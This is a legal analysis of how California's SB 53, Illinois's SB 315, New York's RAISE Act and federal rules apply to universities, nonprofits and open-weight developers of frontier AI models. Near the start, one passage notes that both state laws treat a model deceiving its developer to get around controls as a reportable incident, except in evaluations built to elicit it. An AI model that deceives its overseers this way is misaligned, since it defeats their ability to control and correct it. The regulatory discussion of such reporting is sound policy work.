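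Incident reporting fits published weights less well. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, that leads to death or injury. An open licence authorises nearly everyone to download and modify the weights, so this would rarely arise, except perhaps where someone broke a licence term against removing safeguards. Developers of both open and closed models must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. But California's 15-day deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, and Illinois's 72 hours run from when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. A university cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, and neither law requires it to check if its revenue is below the threshold.

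Developers may also have to report an incident in which a model deceives them to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Both laws exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a laboratory that provokes such behaviour in order to study it does not have to report it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as the duties that begin on 1 January 2027. Transparency and incident reports also begin then, because the Act delays only the framework and the audit, until 1 January 2028. Large developers' 2027 transparency reports must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. A company that already has a framework for California can use that one, but a university new to the field might have nothing to summarise.

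The disclosure statement would be simple for a private university. It requires names, offices and contacts, and the ownership questions concern companies. The fee is harder to predict because each large developer pays a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law, and the Act does not specify the basis for calculating that share. If the state divides the cost equally among a handful of developers, a university would pay as much as the largest AI company.

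### Penalties below the revenue line

Only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaching the transparency and reporting duties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one in Illinois. A nonprofit institute with revenues of $200 million that published a frontier model without a transparency report would break both laws but owe no penalty under either. Neither law expressly provides another remedy, such as a court order to publish the report.

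Illinois has one loosely worded exception. The Act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement and applies it to "any person" with a "large frontier model", a term it never defines. The drafters presumably meant large frontier developers, since only they have to file the statement.

The whistleblower rules have more force against a small developer, at least in California. An employee there can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Illinois's SB 315 creates no private right to sue, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against employees who disclose violations.

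SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Volunteers fall outside that definition, and a doctoral student on a stipend may too. But protected employees may report dangers from any of the developer's general-purpose models, so a university that trains one model above 10^26 operations comes under these rules for its smaller models as well.

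### The revenue test applied to a university

Neither law says which parts of a university's income count as "gross revenues", and the answer can decide which duties apply.

A hypothetical private university trains a frontier model. Last year it charged $300 million in tuition and gave back $80 million of that in scholarships. It received $150 million in research grants and $120 million in gifts and investment income. It also owns a hospital that took in $600 million from patients.

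| Income counted | Total | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition and grants | $450 million | No |
| Tuition, grants, gifts and investment income | $570 million | Yes |
| The same, after subtracting scholarships | $490 million | No |
| Any of these plus the hospital | At least $1.05 billion | Yes |

The word "gross" suggests counting tuition before scholarships are deducted. It is less clear whether gifts count, because in business "revenue" ordinarily means income from selling goods or services. A research grant falls somewhere between a gift and a sale, since the funder usually expects particular work in return. It is also unclear whether donated computing time counts, because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, has no rule for it.

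The ambiguity probably matters least for the institutions best able to train such a model. Stanford in California and the University of Chicago in Illinois are almost certainly above $500 million even without their hospitals. It matters more for a medium-sized university or a research institute with one very generous donor.

A hospital's revenue counts automatically if the hospital is part of the same legal entity as the university. If it is a separate corporation, its revenue counts only if it is an "affiliate", which both laws define as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Neither law defines control. A university that appoints most of a hospital's board probably controls it, but one that only sends its medical students there under an agreement does not, even if both institutions call the hospital affiliated.

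The affiliate rule can also make a small nonprofit count as large. If one founder controls both a research institute and a company with $1 billion in revenue, the two are under common control, so the company's revenue counts towards the institute's total. A nonprofit parent of a commercial AI company also counts as large if the company earns enough.

Universities could use the same rule to stay below the $500 million threshold. Several of them could set up a separate nonprofit to train a model, with no single member in control, so that only the nonprofit's own income would count. It could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and still have an income far below the threshold.

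The test uses income from the previous calendar year, so one unusually large gift could make an institute a large developer for a single year. Many universities end their financial year in summer, so they would have to recalculate their income from January to December.

The revenue threshold is a rough measure of what a noncommercial developer can spend on safety. A university with a hospital spends most of its patient fees on running the hospital and cannot easily divert them to a team that tests AI models. A nonprofit with $400 million in revenue and no activities besides AI development could afford far more testing, but would not be required to do any.

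### Whether a public university is a "person"

In both states, a frontier developer has to be a "person". Illinois closely follows SB 1047's definition, which seems to cover only "nongovernmental" bodies, so the private University of Chicago counts as a person but the public University of Illinois apparently does not. The argument that a public university counts as a corporation is weaker than it was under SB 1047, because SB 315 does not require courts to interpret it liberally.

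The exclusion may also cover foreign public universities. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the universities behind Apertus, are Swiss federal bodies, and the definition does not limit "nongovernmental" to governments in the United States. Private foreign universities are not excluded. Neither are volunteer projects like BigScience, because the definition also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which needs no legal form. The Act does not specify which volunteers would have to publish the transparency report.

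SB 53's AI chapter does not define "person." The chapter is in California's Business and Professions Code, whose general provisions, as given in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009), do not define the term either. Courts would have to use the state's general rules of interpretation.

Corrigan (2024) set out those rules for the California Supreme Court in *Stone v. Alameda Health System*. General words in a statute normally don't cover government agencies unless the legislature expressly includes them. But this rule applies only where covering the agencies would infringe sovereign governmental powers. Corrigan quotes that limit from a 1976 case involving the Regents of the University of California. Evidence of legislative intent overrides both the rule and its limit.

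The results have varied from one statute to another:

- The California Court of Appeal held that public entities are not "persons" who can be sued under the unfair competition law, which is in the same code as SB 53's AI chapter.
- The California Supreme Court held that public school districts are not "persons" who can be sued under the state's False Claims Act.
- A state water agency, however, is a "person" under California's Endangered Species Act. Courthouse News reports that the appeals court thought any other reading would defy logic and common sense.

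The California Attorney General has confirmed in an opinion that laws applying simply to any "person" have bound government bodies where no sovereign power was affected.

The definitions in the False Claims Act and in the labour rules in *Stone* listed typically private organisations, and the court relied heavily on those lists. SB 53 has no such list. Publishing a few facts about a model would hardly stop the University of California from governing itself or teaching, so the sovereign-powers limit favours covering the university. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally. Its findings refer to the state's "remarkable public and private universities", so legislators at least knew that public universities worked on AI.

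There are good arguments against applying SB 53 to the University of California. California's legislature can name the university when it wants a law to cover it, as in the definition in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 117745*, which includes the Regents. SB 53 names the University of California in its section on public computing but not in its definition of a developer. Its findings on who should bear the duties mention companies and "industry actors". Corrigan also notes that early decisions treated the creation of a right to sue the state as one of the harms the general rule was meant to prevent. That reasoning could protect a public university from fines even if the reporting duties applied to it.

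The whistleblower rules raise a separate difficulty because they are in the Labor Code, which has its own definition of "person". Corrigan concluded that this definition affirmatively excludes government employers. But the whistleblower chapter uses the Business and Professions Code's definition of "frontier developer", so it is unclear which code's definition of "person" a court would apply.

SB 53's reporting duties probably cover a public university. Its fines are less certain to apply, and its whistleblower rules may well not apply. The University of California would be unwise to rely on being exempt from all three. A public university in Illinois has a much stronger case for being exempt.

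### Whether an upload is "deployment"

Both laws require a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, but they don't count some kinds of outside access as deployment. California excludes access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model, and Illinois excludes access given mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it.

The extra word helps academic collaborations, but only when the research is on the frontier model itself. If a university shares its model's weights with a group that studies how the network stores facts, Illinois's exclusion clearly applies. California's probably does too, but the group would have to call its work evaluation. If the university gives the same weights to chemists who want help analysing their data, neither exclusion applies, because the chemists aren't researching the model.

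A public upload may qualify. "Primary purpose" is a looser test than the "sole purpose" in the EU's research exemption, so some commercial use would not necessarily disqualify it. It is also unclear whether the developer's or the recipient's purpose counts. A university might sincerely publish its weights so that other scientists can examine them.

Under an ordinary open licence, though, the university has made the model available to anyone for nearly any use, and most people who download it will want to use it rather than study it. Courts in both states would probably call that deployment. A research-only licence would improve the university's position in Illinois. Verifying that each recipient is a researcher would improve it further, but the release would then be closer to shared laboratory access than to open publication.

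A developer below the revenue line would gain little from winning this argument, because it would only be excused from publishing a short report. A large private university would gain more, because its report must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Even with the exclusion, the university would still need a framework that covers risks from internal use as well as release, and it would still have to report incidents and avoid false statements about risk.

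Illinois is slightly less clear than California about people who fine-tune a published frontier model. SB 315 covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. The more natural reading is that a university is covered only if it used that much computing power itself. The text could also be read as counting the original developer's computing against a university that adds a small amount of fine-tuning. That reading is less plausible because it could make a student with one graphics chip a frontier developer for fine-tuning a large enough downloaded model.

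### California's review of its definitions

The set of developers SB 53 covers could change. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the goals the legislature set, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are also well resourced. The department must consider input from academics and the open-source community, among others, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

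These goals could help public projects even without an explicit exemption. If leading companies train models with 10^27 or 10^28 operations while a university has just reached 10^26, the university is no longer at the frontier, and the department could recommend a higher threshold. It could also propose replacing revenue with a measure of resources that excludes hospital income. The legislature would have to pass either change.

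The goals do little to address the legislature's warning that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may become dangerous. If the department keeps the definitions focused on the frontier, they will continue to exclude those models, however capable they become. The warning refers to companies, but a nonprofit's model could raise the same concern, particularly once its weights are public.

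SB 53 also revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. A consortium that includes university representatives must deliver a plan for it by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money. The CalCompute section does not exempt the cluster's users. If the cluster ever became large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, a private university that used it for such a run would be a frontier developer.

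Illinois has no comparable review. An earlier bill with the same name as SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required a state department to recommend updates to the definitions and included plans for a public computing cluster called ILCompute. SB 315 has neither provision. It instead requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from January 2029 on incidents and developments in AI safety, and allows the agency to recommend changes to the Act.

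## New York's RAISE Act and its exemption for universities

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only New York explicitly exempts universities. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium the state set up for academic researchers. A private New York university would still have duties in California and Illinois if people there could use its model, so for now the exemption spares it little more than a third set of filings.

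### From the 2025 bill to section 1426

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed nearly all its duties on a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. The definition excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. This exclusion was unchanged when both houses passed the bill on 12 June.

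Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The exemption now has its own section, 1426, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Exceptions* (2026).

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Rewrite signed in March 2026 |
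|---|---|---|
| Universities covered | Any accredited college or university | Accredited colleges and universities in New York state |
| Activity covered | Academic research | Academic research regarding AI models |
| Duties removed | Those of a large developer | Every duty in the Act |
| Empire AI | Not mentioned | Exempt, with no research condition |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Takes over the duties | No provision |

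The exemption now removes every duty because the rewritten act applies some duties to everyone who trains a frontier model. If the legislature had only excluded universities from the definition of a large developer, they would still have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The rewrite also dropped the $100 million spending test. A university that trained a frontier model but spent less than that would have been outside the 2025 bill even without an exemption, but now it needs one.

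In other ways the exemption became narrower. Under the 2025 wording, chemists who trained a frontier model to study reactions would have qualified because they were doing academic research. A regulator could now object that their research concerns chemistry and not AI models. A court might well exempt them anyway, since it is hard to train a model of that size without doing research on it, but the Act does not define "academic research". It also does not specify whether a university based elsewhere is "in New York state" if it has a campus there. Morrison Foerster's summary of the exemption omits the geographical limit, although it matters a good deal to universities in other states.

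### The transfer clause

Under the 2025 bill, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. Without such a rule, a company could get an exempt university to train a model and then buy it without taking on any duties.

The rewrite removed the clause. All that remains of it in the 2026 text from the New York State Senate is a filing rule, under which a large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes. Summaries based on the 2025 text are unreliable on this and other points. For example, PYMNTS relays an account by the law firm Jones Walker that includes a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite removed that ban too.

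A company that buys a finished model has not trained it or started to train it, so it is not a frontier developer, even if it fine-tunes the model a little. If Cornell sold a frontier model outright to a software company, the sale would hardly be academic research, so Cornell would probably have to publish a transparency report. The company would not have to write a safety framework or report incidents. Cornell might argue that it no longer had to report them either, because the Act requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models.

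The old clause would have been easy to avoid, though. A university that kept even the right to use the model in its own research would not have given up all its rights, so the duties would not have passed to the buyer. Removing the clause therefore matters mainly for outright sales.

### Empire AI

The law that created Empire AI, the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), distinguishes between a consortium and an institute. The consortium is a not-for-profit corporation that builds and runs the institute, a state-owned research and computing facility at the University at Buffalo. Section 1426 exempts both.

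Universities have the most seats on the consortium's board. The board has 14 voting and two advisory members, according to Empire AI's *Press Releases*. Empire AI's *Governance* lists nine people from member universities and medical schools. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, chairs the board, and another member comes from the investment firm B Capital. The state's technology office and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, send observers.

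Most of the money is public. RPI's *EmpireAI Supercomputer* puts the original plan's cost at more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state. StateScoop reports a further $165 million in 2025: $90 million from the state budget, $25 million from the State University of New York (SUNY) and $50 million from new members. The Simons Foundation donated the first machine, Alpha.

Alpha had supported 139 research projects by November 2025, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), which the consultancy wrote for a group that supports the consortium. Each university decides who may apply. Columbia accepts proposals only from full-time staff eligible to lead research projects (Columbia University, *Empire AI*), while the University at Albany accepts requests from faculty, staff, postdoctoral researchers and students (University at Albany, *Empire AI Access Request*).

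The exemption covers the consortium and the institute, not their members or users. The Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's research centre, is a member of the consortium but not a college. If it trained a frontier model on Empire AI's machines, it would have a frontier developer's duties. To do the same without those duties, Cornell and Columbia would have to rely on the universities' exemption, which covers only research.

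If the consortium trained a frontier model and sold access to it, the RAISE Act would not apply. This is unlikely, because Empire AI's founding law gives it a public-interest purpose. But the state expects companies to be involved in some way. The New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024) requires a yearly report, starting in May 2027, that names the institute's private-sector partners and counts the small businesses that get access to its supercomputers. A business that trained its own frontier model there would not share the exemption. If the consortium's staff ran the training for the business, it would be harder to say which of them was the developer.

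Alpha and its successor, Beta, are still too small for the exemption to matter. Columbia University lists 6.3 million service units a year for the two machines, and one unit covers an hour on one of Alpha's chips. Using all of those units at 40% of an H100's peak speed would give about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the state threshold. A new Columbia project can request only 2,000 units at first.

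### Who has no exemption

New York, like Illinois, defines a "person" as a nongovernmental body. The State University of New York and the City University of New York are public, so they probably never needed an exemption. They could perhaps even sell a frontier model without any duties under the Act, unlike Cornell and Columbia, which are private.

For the same reason, the Act probably doesn't cover other states' public universities, so the exemption's geographical limit mainly affects private ones such as Stanford and MIT. The Act applies to any frontier model that is developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, which would include a Stanford model that New Yorkers download and run. If Stanford and Columbia trained a model together, only Columbia would be exempt for its research.

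Independent nonprofits such as the Allen Institute get no exemption, and neither do volunteer projects like BigScience. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt a developer either. These developers would have only the basic duties, though, if their revenue were below the threshold. The exemption therefore matters most to New York's richest private universities, whose revenues would otherwise make them large frontier developers with the full set of duties. As in Illinois, those duties include filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs.

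### Three hard cases

The RAISE Act exempts a university only "to the extent" that it is doing research, so anything else it does with a frontier model is not exempt. The EU's research exemption is stricter, because a model can lose it altogether once science is no longer its sole purpose. A New York university could run a paid service and still be exempt for experiments on the same model, though it is hard to decide where research ends.

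Suppose New York University (NYU) and a large cloud company train a frontier model together. NYU studies how the model learns, and the company keeps the commercial rights. NYU's experiments are exempt, but the exemption does not extend to the company. If the company's engineers and chips did most of the training, it is clearly a frontier developer.

The answer is less clear if the company only paid for the work. It arguably "initiated" the training, but under the Act a frontier developer must also have used the computing power or intend to use it, and the company could reply that NYU used it. A regulator might answer that the company and NYU are a "group of persons acting in concert", which the Act counts as a person and which is not a university. The transfer clause would not have helped if NYU kept the right to study the model. NYU could also have duties of its own, because licensing a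 model for commercial use is hard to describe as research.

A second university trains a frontier model and posts the weights publicly with a scientific paper. The release is arguably exempt, because publishing results is an ordinary part of academic research and other scientists need the weights to check the paper's claims. But the words "to the extent" must exclude something, and the Act treats making a model available to others as a separate step from developing it. Universities also would not need the Act's exclusion for giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model if every academic release were already exempt.

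The university has the slightly better argument, because the exemption requires it to be engaging in research but does not limit what readers may do with the results. If the argument succeeds, nobody has to assess the risks of the released model under New York law, because the university is exempt and a company that downloads the weights and builds a product on them has not trained a frontier model. If the university also sold access to a hosted copy, that service would probably fall outside the exemption.

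In the third case, a company founded by a professor trains a frontier model on university machines. The company is a separate legal person and not an accredited college, so it has the duties of a frontier developer. The university has only supplied computing, which the Act does not regulate. The company's revenue would normally be low enough that it had only the basic duties, but the university's revenue would also count if the university controlled the company.

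The result could change if the professor trained the model as a university employee, for a research project, and founded the company afterwards. The university would be exempt for the training, and the company would have trained nothing. The 2025 transfer clause would have covered the company if it had bought all the rights, but not if it had only licensed the model. A researcher could end up in this position without planning to, or could arrange it to avoid the Act.

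The state's new AI office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, so it could settle some of these cases. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, written after the office opened its registration portal in November 2026, still lists the university exemption but does not explain where academic research ends. The Attorney General's new AI unit, described in Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), will lead enforcement.

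### The AI Alliance's campaign

The AI Alliance, which had also opposed SB 1047, wrote to New York lawmakers in June 2025, calling the bill "unworkable". On 23 November, the group began advertising against it, claiming that the bill would slow job growth. According to Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, the advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

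The Alliance's members include NYU, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth, Notre Dame and other universities. Field asked them whether they knew of their connection to the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by the time the article appeared. Membership alone does not show that NYU or Cornell decided to oppose a bill that would have exempted their research.

The AI Alliance's best argument, made on its campaign page, was that open-source developers cannot foresee or prevent every misuse of their models, so a ban on releases with an "unreasonable risk" would expose them to liability for other people's actions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, required developers to test whether others could misuse or modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. As with SB 1047, the law could have allowed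 a developer to offer a model as a monitored service but not to publish its weights.

Other claims on the page were inaccurate or overstated:

- The page told readers that the bill covered developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or on one distilled from it. But a large developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distillation and nothing else would have had no duties.
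- It claimed there was no exception for research and development. But the main duties began before a developer deployed a model, and the bill did not count training, developing or evaluating a model as deployment.
- It warned that open developers would have to monitor their models and report any unauthorised use within 72 hours. The bill required a report only if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and the 72 hours began when the developer learned of it.

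The Alliance also objected to the university exemption, arguing that it ignored safety concerns about university models and that company laboratories might leave New York or stop working with its academics to escape an uneven burden. The first objection is reasonable, since being trained at a university does not make a model safer, but it is odd coming from the Alliance because many of its members are universities.

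Gounardes answered that the bill did not apply to small developers. In a press release from the New York State Senate, he said it covered only the largest AI companies, those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models. When Jack Clark of Anthropic expressed concern about smaller companies, Gounardes replied that the criticism "misses the mark", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. In these replies, he corrected the $5 million claim but did not address the argument about open weights.

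The rewrite removed most of the requirements that the Alliance had said open developers could not meet. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the provision on distilled models, and the theft or misuse of model weights now counts as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. The Alliance's advertisements deserve little credit for these changes, since the $25,000 spent on them was small compared with the multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign by technology interests in New York and California that San Francisco Public Press describes.

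### Why the exemption exists

The campaign cannot be the reason the bill exempted universities, because the exemption was already in the March 2025 text, which predates the Alliance's letter. A plausible guess is that Gounardes wanted to avoid the academic opposition that SB 1047 had met the year before.

The little other evidence about the rewrite is circumstantial. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reason to rewrite the bill in general, but not to exempt Empire AI. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), which relies on a person familiar with the negotiations, lists several provisions that Hochul wanted to remove, none of which concerns universities.

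Hochul had an interest in Empire AI, which she had launched in 2024, and the consortium's exemption first appeared in the text she negotiated. In July 2026 she paused state permits for very large data centres, but her order excludes Empire AI and academic research at accredited colleges, according to Columbia University. Her office may well have asked for the RAISE Act exemption, though neither text shows who proposed it.

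The state also wants universities to help it supervise companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at SUNY's Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's AI office review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

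## Federal reporting rules, export controls and bills in the United States

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Federal agencies have drafted two binding rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither is in force. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule would have covered universities, nonprofits and individuals. An export rule from January 2025 restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights unless the developer published them.

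### Who had to report under the 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required each company to describe its training plans, state who held the model weights and how it protected them, and report the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It did not require a company to withhold a model, whatever the tests found. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, until the department set its own conditions.

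The order did not define "company". The same section also required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report very large computing clusters. The broader wording there suggests that a university had to report a cluster but not a model.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule based on a much broader reading of the order. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) defined a company as any organised group of persons, whether or not it sought a profit, and listed academic institutions and research centres as possible examples. The reporting duty would have fallen on every "covered U.S. person", which included any citizen, permanent resident or individual in the country, as well as any body organised under federal or state law. The rule would have covered the University of California more clearly than any of the three state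 laws does.

Applying the duty to individuals went beyond the order's wording on models. BIS could still cite the Defense Production Act of 1950, which underlies the order's reporting duties and lets the president demand information from "any person".

Foreign universities such as ETH Zurich had no duty to report. But the order also required the department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models of this size. Under those rules, the government would still have received a report about a foreign university that trained such a model on rented American machines.

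An American university planning a run above 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify BIS by the next quarterly deadline and then answer its questions within 30 days. Once the university had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, or nearly two years. BIS estimated that all developers together would spend 5,000 hours a year on this work. With 15 developers, the most it expected, that would average about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

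Publishing the weights would not have reduced these duties. Among other things, BIS had to ask how the developer protected its weights, which would have mattered little once anyone could download them.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It considered nonprofits only as one kind of "small entity", and concluded that small entities would rarely have enough computing power for the rule to affect them. It did not discuss whether universities deserved an exemption.

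That reasoning does not hold for biological models. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. The biological threshold was the only federal one that many universities could have crossed, so the meaning of "company" mattered most for these models. BIS postponed the problem by leaving them to a separate survey.

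President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order, and the reporting rule never took effect.

### Published weights and the 2025 export rule

The 2023 order had also asked for advice on models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, delivered its report in July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict their release, and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The advice applied equally to companies such as Meta and to universities.

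BIS cited the NTIA report when it left open weights out of its export rule, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to send the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any other country. BIS would normally refuse, because it thought even one leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to the model. It made an exception for certain recipients in 18 countries and territories that it considered low-risk, which did not include Switzerland.

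The table shows what this would have meant for an American university with a model above the threshold.

| What the university does | Licence |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for anyone to use and pass on | Not needed |
| Sends unpublished weights to a laboratory in Germany | Not needed if the exception's conditions are met |
| Sends unpublished weights to a laboratory in Switzerland | Needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
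| Lets the Swiss laboratory use the model online | Not needed |

A university that thought its model too dangerous to publish could not have shared the weights with one trusted laboratory in Zurich, even though publishing them openly would have been legal.

The legal reason is that American export law does not control "published" information, meaning information made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the clause that applied this principle to model weights. A university that released its weights but banned redistribution would probably not have met the definition, and it would not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption either.

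BIS also gave a policy reason. In a passage quoted in the same essay, it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for a different decision about later models.

According to the essay, exemptions like this one made the rule "largely symbolic". That is a fair criticism when it comes to developers willing to publish their models, since the rule did nothing to stop them. But BIS was mainly worried about other countries stealing or diverting closed models. The companies that owned those models had commercial reasons not to publish them, so a licence requirement could still have made a difference.

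The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling a model achieves little when a stronger one is free to download. One very strong open release, from a university or anyone else, could therefore have exempted every weaker closed model. BIS used similar reasoning to justify the threshold of 10^26. It expected controls on weaker models to be ineffective because those models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. Both arguments rely on a marginal-risk comparison between models, which the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not allow.

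The EU does the opposite with open models, withdrawing its exemption once they are powerful enough to count as systemic-risk models.

The rule's limits on chip exports would have affected foreign universities more than its limits on weights. A Swiss university could have bought the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about six months and 10^26 in nearly five years. Larger purchases would normally have counted towards a national allocation of about 50,000 such chips through 2027, and universities had no allocation of their own.

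The rule's main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The government has since applied export controls to individual models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* mentions an abrupt order in June 2026 covering Fable and Mythos, two closed models from Anthropic.

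### Voluntary review in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for government testing of new models. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

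The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Holland & Knight (2026) note that this disclaimer covers publishing and distributing models as well as developing them, so the order gives officials no power to stop a university from posting its model weights.

The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define, as Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* points out. Agencies are to define it using classified benchmarks. A university research group may have no one with a security clearance, so it could find it hard to tell whether its model is covered.

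Officials finished the framework about two months later but did not publish it. Tech Brew reports that it covers only state-of-the-art closed models. If so, the exclusion depends on how a developer releases its model, so a nonprofit with a closed frontier model could still be asked to take part.

The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew guesses that a review would achieve little because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The second guess is more convincing, because Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said the administration is "extremely interested" in building up American open source. Removable safeguards are a poor reason to skip a review, because testing before release is most useful when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

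The accord that the White House and six large technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, and it places no duties on universities or nonprofits. Neither the accord nor the June order displaces the state laws.

### Bills and the future of the state laws

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to put them through a federal evaluation programme before release. Coverage depends on training compute rather than on the type of institution. Congress has not passed the bill.

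Other federal proposals concern preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. According to the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

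An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). His group also disputes the Federal Trade Commission's July 2026 proposal for a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws.

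The White House has also lobbied against state bills. In February 2026 it called a Utah bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and the bill died in the state Senate. The bill's compute and revenue thresholds were the same as California's.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft targeted laws on AI development, which would include the duties in California, New York and Illinois.

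In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what the three state laws require. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bar would apply to existing state laws. States could still apply their general laws and protect minors.

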